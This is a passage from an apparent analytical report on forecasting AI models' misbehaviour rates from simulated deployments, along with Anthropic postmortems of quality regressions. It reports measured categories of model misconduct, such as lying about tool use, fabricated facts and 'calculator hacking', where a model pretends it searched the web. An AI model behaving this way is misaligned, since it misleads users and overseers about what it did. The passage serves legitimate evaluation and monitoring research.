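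The challenging prompts correctly predicted the direction of change in seven of the nine categories, as did the simulation. But the size of a change on these prompts poorly predicted its size in use. Violence had the largest fall in score in the card, yet its rate in use rose by only a fifth, while hate fell less than half as much and its rate in use more than doubled.

### The no-change forecast

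A much simpler method is to predict that every rate will stay the same as under the previous model. This is equivalent to shrinking every estimated change to zero, which ignores the new version's own results.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories. The researchers had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would be more accurate overall, but the data did not support it (p = 0.66). Based on the published rates, the median error was about a factor of 1.5 for both methods.

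To score a forecast rate p for a category, they used

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

which is larger the more surprising the observed count K is under that forecast. They then averaged the difference in score between the two methods over the 20 categories. The p-value comes from a permutation test over all 2²⁰ combinations of signs for those differences.

This score gives most weight to common behaviours, and three categories dominate it.

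| Behaviour | Rate for GPT-5.2 (no-change forecast) | Simulated rate for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted a threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly, which gave it an advantage over the other method. Its error on fabricated facts cancelled that advantage, and its error on calculator hacking made it the less accurate of the two. Because the comparison depended so heavily on these three categories, the test could not have detected a modest overall advantage for either method.

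The registered baseline for fabricated facts was 74 per 100,000 because someone had copied the number wrongly. Correcting it after the team had seen the outcomes raised the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66. The simulation did better when compared with rates predicted from the challenging prompts, with lower error than those predictions in six of nine categories and a p-value of 0.047. The researchers don't treat this as confirmation, because they had also corrected those predictions after seeing the outcomes.

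The simulation beat the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This result is less impressive because selecting categories by how much they changed guarantees that the no-change forecast is wrong by at least that factor in each one. In the other nine categories, the same selection favours the no-change forecast, and the simulation beat it in only three.

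The no-change forecast was hard to beat, even though the typical change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 across the 20 categories was about 0.76 on the natural log scale, or a factor of two. Leaving out the two most extreme categories lowers this to 0.6. The worked example used a prior with a spread of only 0.15 in log-odds, which is nearly the same scale when failures are rare. A spread of 0.5 would make H's estimated fall about five times as large. The 0.76 includes sampling noise and changes in what users asked, so the spread due to the models alone must be smaller. H's failure rate is also much higher than any in the 20 categories. Even so, a typical change this large is a reason to doubt a very tight prior.

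### Bias in the simulation

Williams and colleagues attribute the result partly to a fixed bias in their pipeline, which matters most where the true rate hardly changed. To measure this bias, they simulated GPT-5.4 on its own users' conversations and compared the simulated replies with the real ones. The model and the conversations were the same, so any gap beyond sampling noise came from the simulation. To measure the effect of using older conversations, they compared simulations of GPT-5.4 on conversations from GPT-5.2 with simulations on conversations from GPT-5.4.

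The largest errors came mostly from the simulation. The worst was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted a rate 21 times too low, and predicted that the rate would fall when it actually rose. Without errors from the simulation, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulation ran on different software from the system serving users, and they have since changed this.

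If the simulation is similarly biased for both versions, a developer can cancel much of the bias by simulating both and applying the simulated change to the old version's real rate. The published rates allow a rough check of this method for GPT-5.4 on the nine categories that the challenging prompts cover.

| Forecast | Median error |
|---|---:|
| Simulated rate, taken directly | 1.49 times |
| Old real rate, no change | 1.35 times |
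| Old real rate with half the simulated change, on a log scale | 1.27 times |
| Old real rate with the full simulated change | 1.25 times |

Removing the bias helped more than any choice about shrinkage. The difference between the last two rows is far too small to show how much to shrink the estimates, and the study itself did not test shrunken estimates against outcomes.

Tools are harder to simulate because their output depends on files and websites that change. For 120,000 internal coding sessions, the researchers had a language model imitate the tools' responses. Another model was shown a real and a simulated session and asked to pick the real one. At first it chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after the imitating model got access to resources including the original session, the code as it stood at the time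 and examples of past tool responses.

### Variation within one deployment

Rates of misbehaviour also changed while the same model was in use. Williams and colleagues compared the variation in weekly rates within each deployment with the changes between one deployment and the next. The median variation was larger within deployments than between adjacent ones. Above the 75th percentile, the variation between deployments was larger, so the largest shifts still came with new models.

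Some of the variation within deployments probably has causes other than changes in what users ask. OpenAI updated the standing instructions and made other adjustments while the models were in use, so a model did not always behave the same way throughout its deployment. Weekly samples are also smaller than the sample for a whole deployment, so the rates for rare categories fluctuate more by chance. The comparison excludes GPT-5.4 because its data covered too short a period.

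A standard error that accounts only for the sampling of items treats the true rate as fixed. Suppose a developer takes equally large samples of replies from the old and new versions and finds 400 bad replies in each. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates extends only about 15% in either direction. If the choice of weeks typically shifts the log of that ratio by 0.3 as well, the interval extends to a factor of about 1.8 in either direction. As with a change of grader, more replies from the same weeks would hardly narrow it.

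Comparing two versions on the same prompts avoids this problem, but the result applies only to similar prompts. A developer can estimate the extra error in real use by comparing different weeks of the old version's deployment, when the model hadn't changed. Williams and colleagues also suggest using conversations from the most recent weeks, since these probably resemble the ones the new version will handle.

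### What the forecasts leave untested

All of this evidence comes from one company's researchers studying its own models. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to train on their data, and excluded business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files. The same model graded the simulated and real replies, so any kind of harm it misses will be left out of both counts, and the forecast will still look accurate. Grading some categories also depends on the tested model revealing its intentions in its written reasoning.

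OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and a severe category like H may well be rarer than that in ordinary use. The researchers also searched GPT-5.4's real replies for new kinds of misalignment and found none. Any kind occurring in more than about one reply in 35,000 should have appeared at least ten times among the roughly 700,000 replies. The researchers set that limit with a Bonferroni correction for up to ten new kinds, and assumed that their search would catch any kind that appeared ten times. The only evidence of the search's sensitivity is that the same kind of search, run retrospectively on a simulation of GPT-5.1, would have found calculator hacking.

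Outsiders can make similar but less accurate forecasts using WildChat, a public set of conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. They identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time.

OpenAI has since changed how it reports these forecasts. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compared a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol with a simulation of GPT-5.5, which should cancel any bias the two simulations share. It found two significant changes, a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content and a fall of about 40% in bad replies on mental health. The test used a 10% significance threshold and did not correct for the number of categories, so one or both changes could be due to chance. In the earlier study, the simulation also predicted the wrong direction of change for sexual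 content at all three version changes.

OpenAI says it could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. Each improvement to the method will cause the same problem unless the developer keeps the old version of the simulation running long enough to score its forecasts.

### Declines that users noticed

Sometimes users notice a decline that evaluations have missed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run Claude. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. It began on 5 August 2025 and affected about 0.8% of requests until a routine change on 29 August increased the share, which peaked at 16%. The other two interfered with how the models chose words, so that an English answer might contain a few Thai or Chinese characters.

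Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic had trouble distinguishing their reports from the usual variation in feedback and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Anthropic's evaluations didn't show the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company also says it relied too heavily on "noisy evaluations".

Noise alone could have hidden the fault early on, when it affected 0.8% of requests. If a misrouted request was 20 percentage points more likely to fail, the fault would have lowered the average score by 0.16 points at that stage, a third of the standard error in category A. At 16% of requests, it would have lowered the score by 3.2 points, which would be easy to detect in A, but only if test requests were routed the same way as users' requests. The average also doesn't show that some users were affected more than others, because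 a user whose request reached the wrong server was likely to be sent there again.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a later case, from March and April 2026, involving three changes to its coding tool. Again, neither the evaluations nor Anthropic's own use of the tool reproduced the problems at first. Willison (2026) pointed out on his blog that the complaints were justified but the models had not caused the problems. A comparison of model versions under fixed settings would not have detected them.

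The evaluations fell short in a different way for each change. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster, and its tests showed slightly worse results. It judged the loss acceptable, but users disagreed, so the mistake was in how large a loss it chose to accept. Another change was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour away, but a bug deleted it again at every later turn. Only a test with a long pause would trigger that bug, and few tests would include one.

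The remaining change was an instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of testing showed no regressions. Anthropic later removed instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both models tested. Anthropic doesn't give the number of items or evaluations, so the drop could be partly due to chance. Removing the instruction was still reasonable, because users were already complaining and deleting two sentences has little downside.

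After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing on the systems that serve users. After the 2026 faults, it promised to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to the tool's standing instructions, have more staff use the public version, and release risky changes gradually. Gradual release also lets the developer compare users who have the change with users who don't during the same week, so that drift over time affects both groups equally.
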